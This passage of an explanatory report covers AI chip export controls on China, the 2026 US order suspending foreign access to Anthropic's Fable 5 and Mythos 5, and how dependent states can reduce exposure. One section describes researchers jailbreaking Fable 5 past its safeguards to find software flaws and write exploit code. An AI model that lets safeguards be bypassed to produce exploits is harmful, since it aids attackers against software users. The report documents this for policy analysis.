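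The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and says that Huawei is falling behind. It expected the best American chips, then five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. TrendForce's summary of those figures has Huawei's total output falling from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. However, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) has since reported that a training version of Huawei's next chip will arrive nine months early, though the company admits that it can't meet demand.

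SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's factories. It put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But these dies are only the computing part of an AI chip, which also needs memory, and SMIC has to make phone processors and other products on the same lines.

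The controls have held back Chinese models much less than Chinese chips, and the models are only about three months behind the best public American ones. Chinese developers still say that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If that happens, Chinese models could begin to fall about as far behind American ones as Chinese chips have.

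#### What they provoked

Some Chinese innovations respond directly to American rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 export limits. Its engineers rewrote low-level software to lose less time moving data between the chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many such improvements, which Chinese companies then published for everyone to use. But V3 is poor evidence that China can do without American chips, since it was trained on ones that DeepSeek could buy legally until October 2023.

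The controls also set off a rush to buy chipmaking equipment. Sales in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, as factories stocked up before Washington tightened the rules again. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen, coordinated partly by Huawei, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

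Chinese buyers have moved to Chinese suppliers as well. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two firms are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect that 90% share. Such a share would show that China had replaced its foreign suppliers, but not that it had enough chips, since local firms can hold most of a market even when supply is short.

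#### Why nobody knows what would have happened otherwise

China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. It created its first national chip fund in 2014 and launched its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. As with the Soviet bomb, foreign pressure accelerated a programme that already existed, but it is hard to tell by how much.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, which makes it even harder to tell how much the controls spurred Chinese chip development. Chinese demand for AI chips and investment in making them would have soared without the controls too. Hugging Face finds that Chinese chip development and American controls increased together, but the AI boom could explain much of the increase in both.

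Researchers have also never had a period of complete denial to study, because Nvidia sold weakened chips, smugglers brought in strong ones, and Chinese companies rented more abroad. When Washington relaxed the rules in 2025, Beijing stopped its companies from taking full advantage. The controls may have permanently convinced Chinese leaders not to rely on American suppliers, or the leaders might have protected their own chipmakers anyway.

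The evidence is strongest for manufacturing, where engineers can trace a specific weakness to a missing machine. It is much weaker for the claim that controls have on balance sped China up, because that requires Chinese companies to have gained more from being forced to economise than they lost by having less computing power. They could have tried the same efficient methods with more chips.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

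Chinese policy mostly emphasises the use of AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI agents and devices through the economy, with targets of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It has no comparable target for superintelligence. This fits Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China is not obviously racing. They add that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race between the two countries. Technology companies that want subsidies and light regulation have an obvious interest in promoting that story.

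The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this as a reason not to stop American AI development. DeepSeek also says its goal is AGI. Chinese AI is also less open than it looks. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, partly because officials feared leaks.

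Wu was also selling cloud services, and Alibaba's three-year budget is modest by American standards. Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion in 2025 alone, including on warehouses. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss Alibaba's ambitions as marketing while treating those of OpenAI or Meta as proof of an American race, since private companies lead the pursuit of superintelligence in both countries. Whatever its government intends, a follower three months behind also puts pressure on the leader.

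China's emphasis on adoption could be a result of the controls. A government with few chips would have good reason to promote practical uses and efficient models even if it wanted superintelligence above all. The controls don't explain as easily why Chinese companies give away their best models, since a state that expected AI to bring it a decisive advantage would probably keep such models secret.

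Chinese leaders at least take the idea seriously enough to discuss it. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A week later President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

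A Chinese crash programme would probably be organised differently from today's competing companies. Beijing might gather its scarce chips in one laboratory, stop the release of model weights and hide its leading researchers, as Stalin hid physicists in closed cities. The nearest known equivalent is the Shenzhen lithography project, an effort to replace a machine that other countries refuse to sell to China.

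## Whether the leading power cuts off its friends

The United States aimed its chip controls mainly at a rival, but in June 2026 it used the same body of law to bar all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from two American AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it is the best evidence so far of what can happen to friendly countries that depend on American AI.

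### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and repair weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials say that after the government learned of this, they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario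 Amodei, refused and that the administration acted reluctantly.

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

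Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued that recalling every model with a weakness this narrow would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

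Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same software weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation. He said such assessments were the job of the department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the order was so urgent.

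Access came back in stages, and on different terms for the two models.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public worldwide | Open to selected organisations |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Open to a list of American organisations |
| 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Still only for approved American organisations |

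The letter of 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

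Lifting the controls did not by itself restore foreign access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only around September. Even then, neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Washington was responsible for only part of the delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months arguing over the terms.

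### A rule about foreign spies, applied to everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately impose a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about those services, but says that nobody had ever used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.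 The requirement applied to users in allied countries, such as a hospital in Manchester, as well as to Russian spy agencies.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether anything had left the country. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so only its answers went abroad. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

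Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make, that giving foreign developers access is a little like giving them the technology, because access makes distillation possible. The essay finds this weak, because the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal framework was at least plausible on its face. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

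In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. Kessler testified the following month that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. This should interest allies more than the dispute over the word "export". The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every American ally without the consent of the officials who manage those alliances.

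### What the allies said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was restrained. Two days after the order, he said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In his view, the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to find other suppliers.

The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against America's partners (Emirates 24/7, 2026, *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, added that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, went much further and compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament,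 took the opposite view and argued that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a single unnamed source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The same article says insiders expected Trump to lift the ban for everyone rather than make special arrangements for any country, and he did so for Fable 5. The refusal may therefore show little about how Washington regards Britain in particular, but it does suggest that a close alliance gave London no quick way to regain access.

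The EU also held talks with the White House. Anthropic had been willing to supply Europe, but the US government had stopped it, so Europeans had to negotiate with Washington (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

### Why it did little damage

In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) argued a week after the order that Europe was not much worse off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and remained on sale, open-weight models were only months behind, and most work in the European economy did not need the best model. European governments had built American cloud services deeply into their administration and critical infrastructure, but had not yet done the same with American AI.

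The timing also limited the harm. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when the order came, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, although The Next Web describes British hospitals and financial firms losing a tool that they had integrated into their work. The same order a year after release would have done far more harm.

Cybersecurity was the main exception, as Shamir acknowledged. Defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, so a slightly better model can matter a great deal. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The substitute, GPT-5.5, completed the attack once in ten attempts, less often than Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe,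 signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions.

Shamir's argument also depended on Washington leaving the other American companies alone. On 26 June, a week after he published it, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. For a few days, foreigners could not freely use the newest models from either company. They could still use GPT-5.5, so they lost little in practice. If Washington ever restricted all the leading American models, old and new, its allies would have to use the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. That would set them back by months, and by more if the gap between those models and the leading American ones widened.

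Repeated bans could matter more than any single one. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, points out that British companies build their products on American models, and would always be a step behind American competitors if such bans became frequent.

### Restraint or arbitrary power?

Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States was trying to make its allies do anything. It announced no demand that Britain or France could meet to regain access to the models. The stated reason for the controls was a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and they ended after Anthropic closed it.

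There are two other explanations of the government's motives. One is that it wanted to punish Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment, though Sacks denied any connection. The other explanation, which Shamir considers plausible, is that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used export controls because it had no better tool.

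On any of these accounts, the allies were bystanders. Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence is mostly about states that deliberately exploit a chokepoint. The June order shows that a dependent country can also lose access because of a quarrel or a scare that has nothing to do with it. Good behaviour would not protect it from that, and neither would a promise by Washington never to coerce its friends.

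The government may have reversed course quickly because Anthropic had dealt with a real danger, or because the company's political standing had improved. The first explanation is harder to accept because the government never published a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and it left comparable models alone. During those weeks, Amodei also met Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said that he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the unpredictability is itself harmful, because it confuses investors and makes international cooperation on AI safety harder. Kessler did not sound regretful when he told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

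Self-interest probably explains some of the speed. American customers had also lost access to the models. Foreign researchers at Anthropic could not work on the company's best system, and Shamir thought that keeping the controls would be close to telling the company to stop developing AI. Nye expected this kind of shared damage to restrain powerful states.

Disruption to Americans may not restrain Washington next time. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell Americans from foreigners, and Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals in case more controls follow. Once suppliers can sort their customers by nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing American voters, and would be under less pressure to relent. The letter of 26 June was a step in that direction because it spared American organisations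 and the foreigners who worked for them, while allied governments were left waiting.

### Four other cases

#### Mythos Preview

Allies were already waiting for access to Anthropic's best model before the government stepped in. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected companies and agencies, mostly American at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first foreign organisations to test it. The EU waited about two months for an offer of access. The programme eventually grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO.

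Anthropic itself chose to withhold Mythos, and not every ally minded. Canada's AI minister called the decision "responsible" (Global News, *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’*, 2026). Those left out also benefited, because Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, many in software used worldwide.

It is unclear how much access Europe had to lose on 12 June, because The Next Web describes ENISA both as having been in talks about access and as having been cut off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept Mythos Preview after ENISA lost its access.

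#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the United States divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each other country could buy up to roughly 50,000 chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres.

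Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite belonging to NATO, and the European Commission protested that the rule split the EU's single market. Washington's main stated aim was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. But the rule also used access as a bargaining tool, offering to double a country's limit if its government aligned its export controls and technology security with America's.

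The limits never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was dropping the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the decision as a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Harvard Law Review says the government rescinded it. The difference matters to a country in the middle tier because a government can resume enforcing an existing rule much faster than it can write a new one.

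#### Intelligence for Ukraine

The clearest case of pressure on a partner involved satellites and intelligence rather than AI models. On 28 February 2025 Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled on camera at the White House. Within days the United States stopped sending weapons to Ukraine and suspended intelligence sharing. It also blocked Ukrainian accounts on a government system that supplied satellite images from the American company Maxar.

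American officials made little effort to hide the purpose of the suspension. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Trump had doubted whether Zelensky was committed to peace. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg said the Ukrainians had "brought it on themselves". On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted the roughly week-long suspension the same day.

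People still disagree about how much the suspension harmed Ukraine. Russian troops recaptured most of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region that week and in the days after. However, they had been gaining ground there for months, and their surprise attack through a disused gas pipeline must have taken more than a few days to prepare. Reports also differed on whether Ukraine had lost all American intelligence or mainly the kind it used to choose targets. Ukraine had few substitutes for either, which may be why it gave in to American pressure so quickly.

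#### Email at the International Criminal Court

Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025 over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and its investigations of Americans. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

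Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed part of this account, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft did not deny that Khan himself had been disconnected, and said it had been in touch with the court throughout. It remains unclear whether the company or the court made the final decision to disconnect him, but the sanctions were the cause, and unlike the suspension in Ukraine they had no end date. A French judge at the court, Nicolas Guillou, later told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts too. The court is not a state, but most of America's European allies belong to it. That autumn it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

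### How often, and to what end

These five cases fall within about 18 months. A private company was responsible for one of them, Mythos Preview, and another, the Diffusion Rule, never came into force. In the other three, the American government caused partners, or an institution they support, to lose access to digital services. In two of those three, it was trying to change the other side's behaviour. Ukraine gave Washington what it wanted within days, but the court did not withdraw its warrant.

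Washington used its power most bluntly against a country at war and a court it does not recognise. It has not openly used AI models or chips to force a concession from a rich ally such as Germany or Japan. Those countries have more to offer in return, and Washington would lose more by offending them. But judging by the June order, they can still lose access by accident, and their wealth did not protect them then.

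Three cases are too few to give a rate, and a count of cut-offs misses threats that succeed without one. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators, pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals agreement, had raised the possibility of shutting off Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on. Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, denied the report. The service stayed on, and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. It had other reasons to sign, including the hope of more American weapons, so the effect of the reported threat, if any, is unknown.

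## What dependent states can do to reduce their exposure

A state that wants to withstand a cut-off has to prepare before the dispute starts. Ukraine, for example, could not have bought or built a replacement for American intelligence within a week in March 2025. A dependent state can build its own systems, keep several suppliers, or hold something that the leading power needs. It can also pool resources with other middle powers, states with real economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own.

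| Strategy | Cost | Time before it helps | Control it removes | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building at home | About $1 billion for a modest national programme, far more for a broad industry | Two to ten years | A foreign operator's power to watch or stop a service | Foreign power over chips |
| Keeping several suppliers | A small addition to running costs | Weeks for models, longer for cloud services | One company's power to cut off a customer | A government's power over every supplier under its law |
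| Pooling with other middle powers | Hundreds of billions of dollars, shared | Several years | As for building at home, but in more layers | Foreign power over chips, and partners' power over one another |
| Holding something the leader needs | Little if the industry exists, decades of investment if not | At once if the industry exists | None directly, but a cut-off would cost the leader more | All of it |

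Most governments combine these strategies. None has found a cheap way to escape foreign control over advanced chips.

### Building at home

The EU plans up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion from governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI. That is about 20 times the planned European total.

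India spends much less and aims lower. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about $1.2 billion over five years. The mission offers Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised time on some 38,000 AI chips and supports companies such as Sarvam AI, which trains models for Indian languages. Most of the chips are American designs, so Washington could stop India from buying more, though it could not easily withdraw a model whose weights are already on Indian computers.

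#### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU also wants to use public spending to create customers for European suppliers, and the Commission proposed a law to do this on 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington's order to Anthropic. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold more than 70%. The Commission fears that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services. It also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030, because a shortage at home leads European firms to use foreign companies' infrastructure.

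The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "assurance levels" (Grosswald, *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*). Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that these levels are more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it.

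| Level | What a supplier must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Covers about 70% of public-sector activities, which would escape the proposal's full risk criteria |
| 2 | Independence from non-EU countries | Leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with big American companies |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | The Commission could later recognise a non-EU country as an exception |
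| 4 | Control of the whole supply chain, without foreign interference | Applies to about 1% of public purchasing |

Each member state would assess the risks of its public functions and decide which level each one needs. Suppliers would have to meet that level to sell to the public body. The law firm William Fry's *Cloud Computing, AI and EU Cloud Control* describes the exceptions as narrow and temporary. Governments would also have to aim to give at least 25% of their cloud and AI contracts to innovative small and medium-sized firms, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Private companies could buy what they like, though WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the Commission could later make some critical industries assess and reduce their risks.

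None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal and reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The rules would apply a year after entering into force, so they would not take effect before late 2028.

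Warso and Irion object most to the legal test for the higher levels. A public function qualifies only if it contributes to "the preservation of public order", so a government that wanted strict rules for its schools or tax office might not be able to impose them, and an apparent minimum standard could become a maximum. They also note that the proposal counts dependence on foreign software but expressly excludes hardware. Grosswald says that the top level would effectively require European hardware, but Warso and Irion's account is probably more reliable because it comes from a close legal study of the text. No European company makes an AI processor that could replace Nvidia's, so a strict hardware rule would be very hard to meet anyway.

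AI models are another gap. The European Commission counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but not the system itself or its underlying model. A ministry could therefore buy an approved service built around an American model, and the model's owner would still have to obey an American order to withdraw it.

Recent experience supports the criticism of the lower levels. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. Bleu, a company that Orange and Capgemini own, also offers Microsoft's software, which puts a French operator between the customer and American law. But without Microsoft's updates, Bleu's service would gradually become unsafe. Researchers at Stanford found in July 2026 that products sold as sovereign AI often change where the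 computers are and whose law applies, but not who controls the underlying technology.

The proposal could still do some good if governments moved their most sensitive work to the third and fourth levels. A foreign order would then do less damage, and European suppliers would gain customers they could rely on. This is a much smaller change than the one the Commission promises, which is to reduce Europe's overall reliance on foreign clouds by 2035, though it gives no target share.

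A companion proposal, Chips Act 2.0, would encourage investment in advanced chips and try to secure buyers for them. The first Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip supply from 10% in 2020 to 20% in 2030. ECFR's *Chips on the menu* quotes a description of this goal as "essentially aspirational", and the EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected the share to reach only 11.7%.

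#### Japan's robot models, layer by layer

Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing AI models for robots, factories and transport. It is one of the stronger national programmes, because Japan has excellent robot makers and decades of factory data. But Brookings finds that Noetra will depend on American processors, and it has further dependencies in other layers of the technology.

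| Layer | Japan's position | Who could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory data | Japanese firms can train shared models without moving the data out of their plants | Nobody abroad |
| Models | Japanese developers can keep the weights | Nobody abroad, once training ends |
| Electricity | Japan imports most of its fuel | Fuel exporters, or a navy that blocks shipping |
| AI processors | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | The United States, by blocking deliveries, replacements or software support |
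| Chip manufacturing | Nvidia relies mainly on TSMC's plants in Taiwan | Taiwan, the United States, or China through a blockade |
| Robot motors | Many need rare earth magnets | China, which refines most rare earths |

No foreign government could switch off Noetra's finished models overnight, which is an advantage over a hosted American service. But Noetra does not expect its first major model until around the 2028 financial year, or its main robotics model until about 2030. A ban on chips before then could leave it without any finished models. Brookings suggests that Japan and its partners stockpile processors, support chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, and keep open-weight models in reserve, though it accepts that these steps would not close the gap in computing power.

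### Keeping several suppliers

A second supplier is the cheapest protection. Suppose that losing its AI service would cost a ministry €2 million a week, and that replacing the service would take 20 weeks from scratch but only two with a tested backup from a second supplier. The backup would save €36 million in a cut-off, so at €1 million a year it would be worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above about 2.8%. If both suppliers were American and half of all cut-offs affected both, that threshold would double to about 5.6%.

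The EU's proposal would only require public bodies to consider using several suppliers. Warso and Irion want using several suppliers to be the default. It would be easier to start with AI than with cloud services because, as Shamir observed, European governments do not yet depend on American AI as heavily.

In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. European law led an American company to cut off an Indian one, so a country that switched from American suppliers to European ones would still be exposed to sanctions.

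For physical goods, finding a second supplier takes far longer. Japan helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas after a scare over Chinese rare earths in 2010. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took more than a decade.

Buying from both the United States and China protects a country against either one, as long as both tolerate it. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from American and Chinese investment while being in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration and also joined China's new AI cooperation organisation. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department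 would send it. If Washington enforced such a rule, countries would have to choose a side and would lose the protection of buying from both.

### Hosting data centres

Some governments hope to gain influence by offering land and electricity to foreign AI companies. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Chatham House calls its choice "alignment executed from a position of strength". The Emirati company G42 is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to run. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, on condition that G42 met American security and reporting rules.

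The UAE can close this data centre, but it cannot make OpenAI keep providing the service or Nvidia deliver more chips if the American government forbids them to. Being able to close a data centre gives a host state some bargaining power if the foreign company badly needs the site. But few American companies would be helpless without one foreign site, because most of the world's AI computing power is on American soil.

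Hosting data centres can also expose a state to attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE.

Kenya has less to bargain with. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment there, including a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. The plan was to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt, around two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand. G42 would build the centre and Microsoft would run its cloud there, so Kenya would supply the land and power but not the operator or the chips. The Carnegie Endowment complained in 2025 that Washington had focused on a few rich dictatorships, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and mostly overlooked countries like Kenya. It warned that without an American offer, these countries might ignore American complaints about their growing ties with China.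 This suggests that Kenya's best bargaining asset is its freedom to buy elsewhere.

African companies can own more of the computing infrastructure. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has bought Nvidia chips for a data centre in South Africa and plans others in Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and Morocco. Its customers no longer depend on an American cloud company, but Cassava still needs American permission to expand.

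A local data centre helps mainly against breaks in undersea cables, slow connections and some foreign demands for data. It protects against being cut off from foreign technology only if local people can run it, local companies own the chips, and the model's weights are stored there under a licence that stays valid during a dispute with the supplier's country.

### Pooling with other middle powers

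Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea start with a joint project around Noetra. Japan would contribute robotics and factory data, South Korea would contribute memory chips and a growing group of model developers, and Europe would contribute money and a large market. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean AI models in 2025, a large number for a country of its size, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

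The partners would make AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the equipment, rather than try to match American chatbots. They could not hope to compete with China on price, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But a railway regulator might refuse a Chinese-made controller however cheap it was.

Brookings estimates that such an effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. It hopes governments can make up part of the difference by becoming customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that to joint AI projects, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the total public money for the gigafactories. Suppliers could borrow against those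 orders, as Airbus did with orders from its first airline customers.

Airbus is an encouraging precedent for a middle-power coalition, because European countries together built a company that could compete with Boeing. Gaia-X, a European project to connect cloud services, was less successful. It spent years on standards and pilot projects, but had little capital and no product for which any one company was responsible. A middle-power coalition could easily run into similar problems, because every government would want the data centres on its own soil and its own companies in charge, and Japanese and Korean firms do not entirely trust each other with their technology. Brookings suggests giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, and taking big decisions by a large majority so that no single country can block them. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral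 coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours small groups whose members have different strengths.

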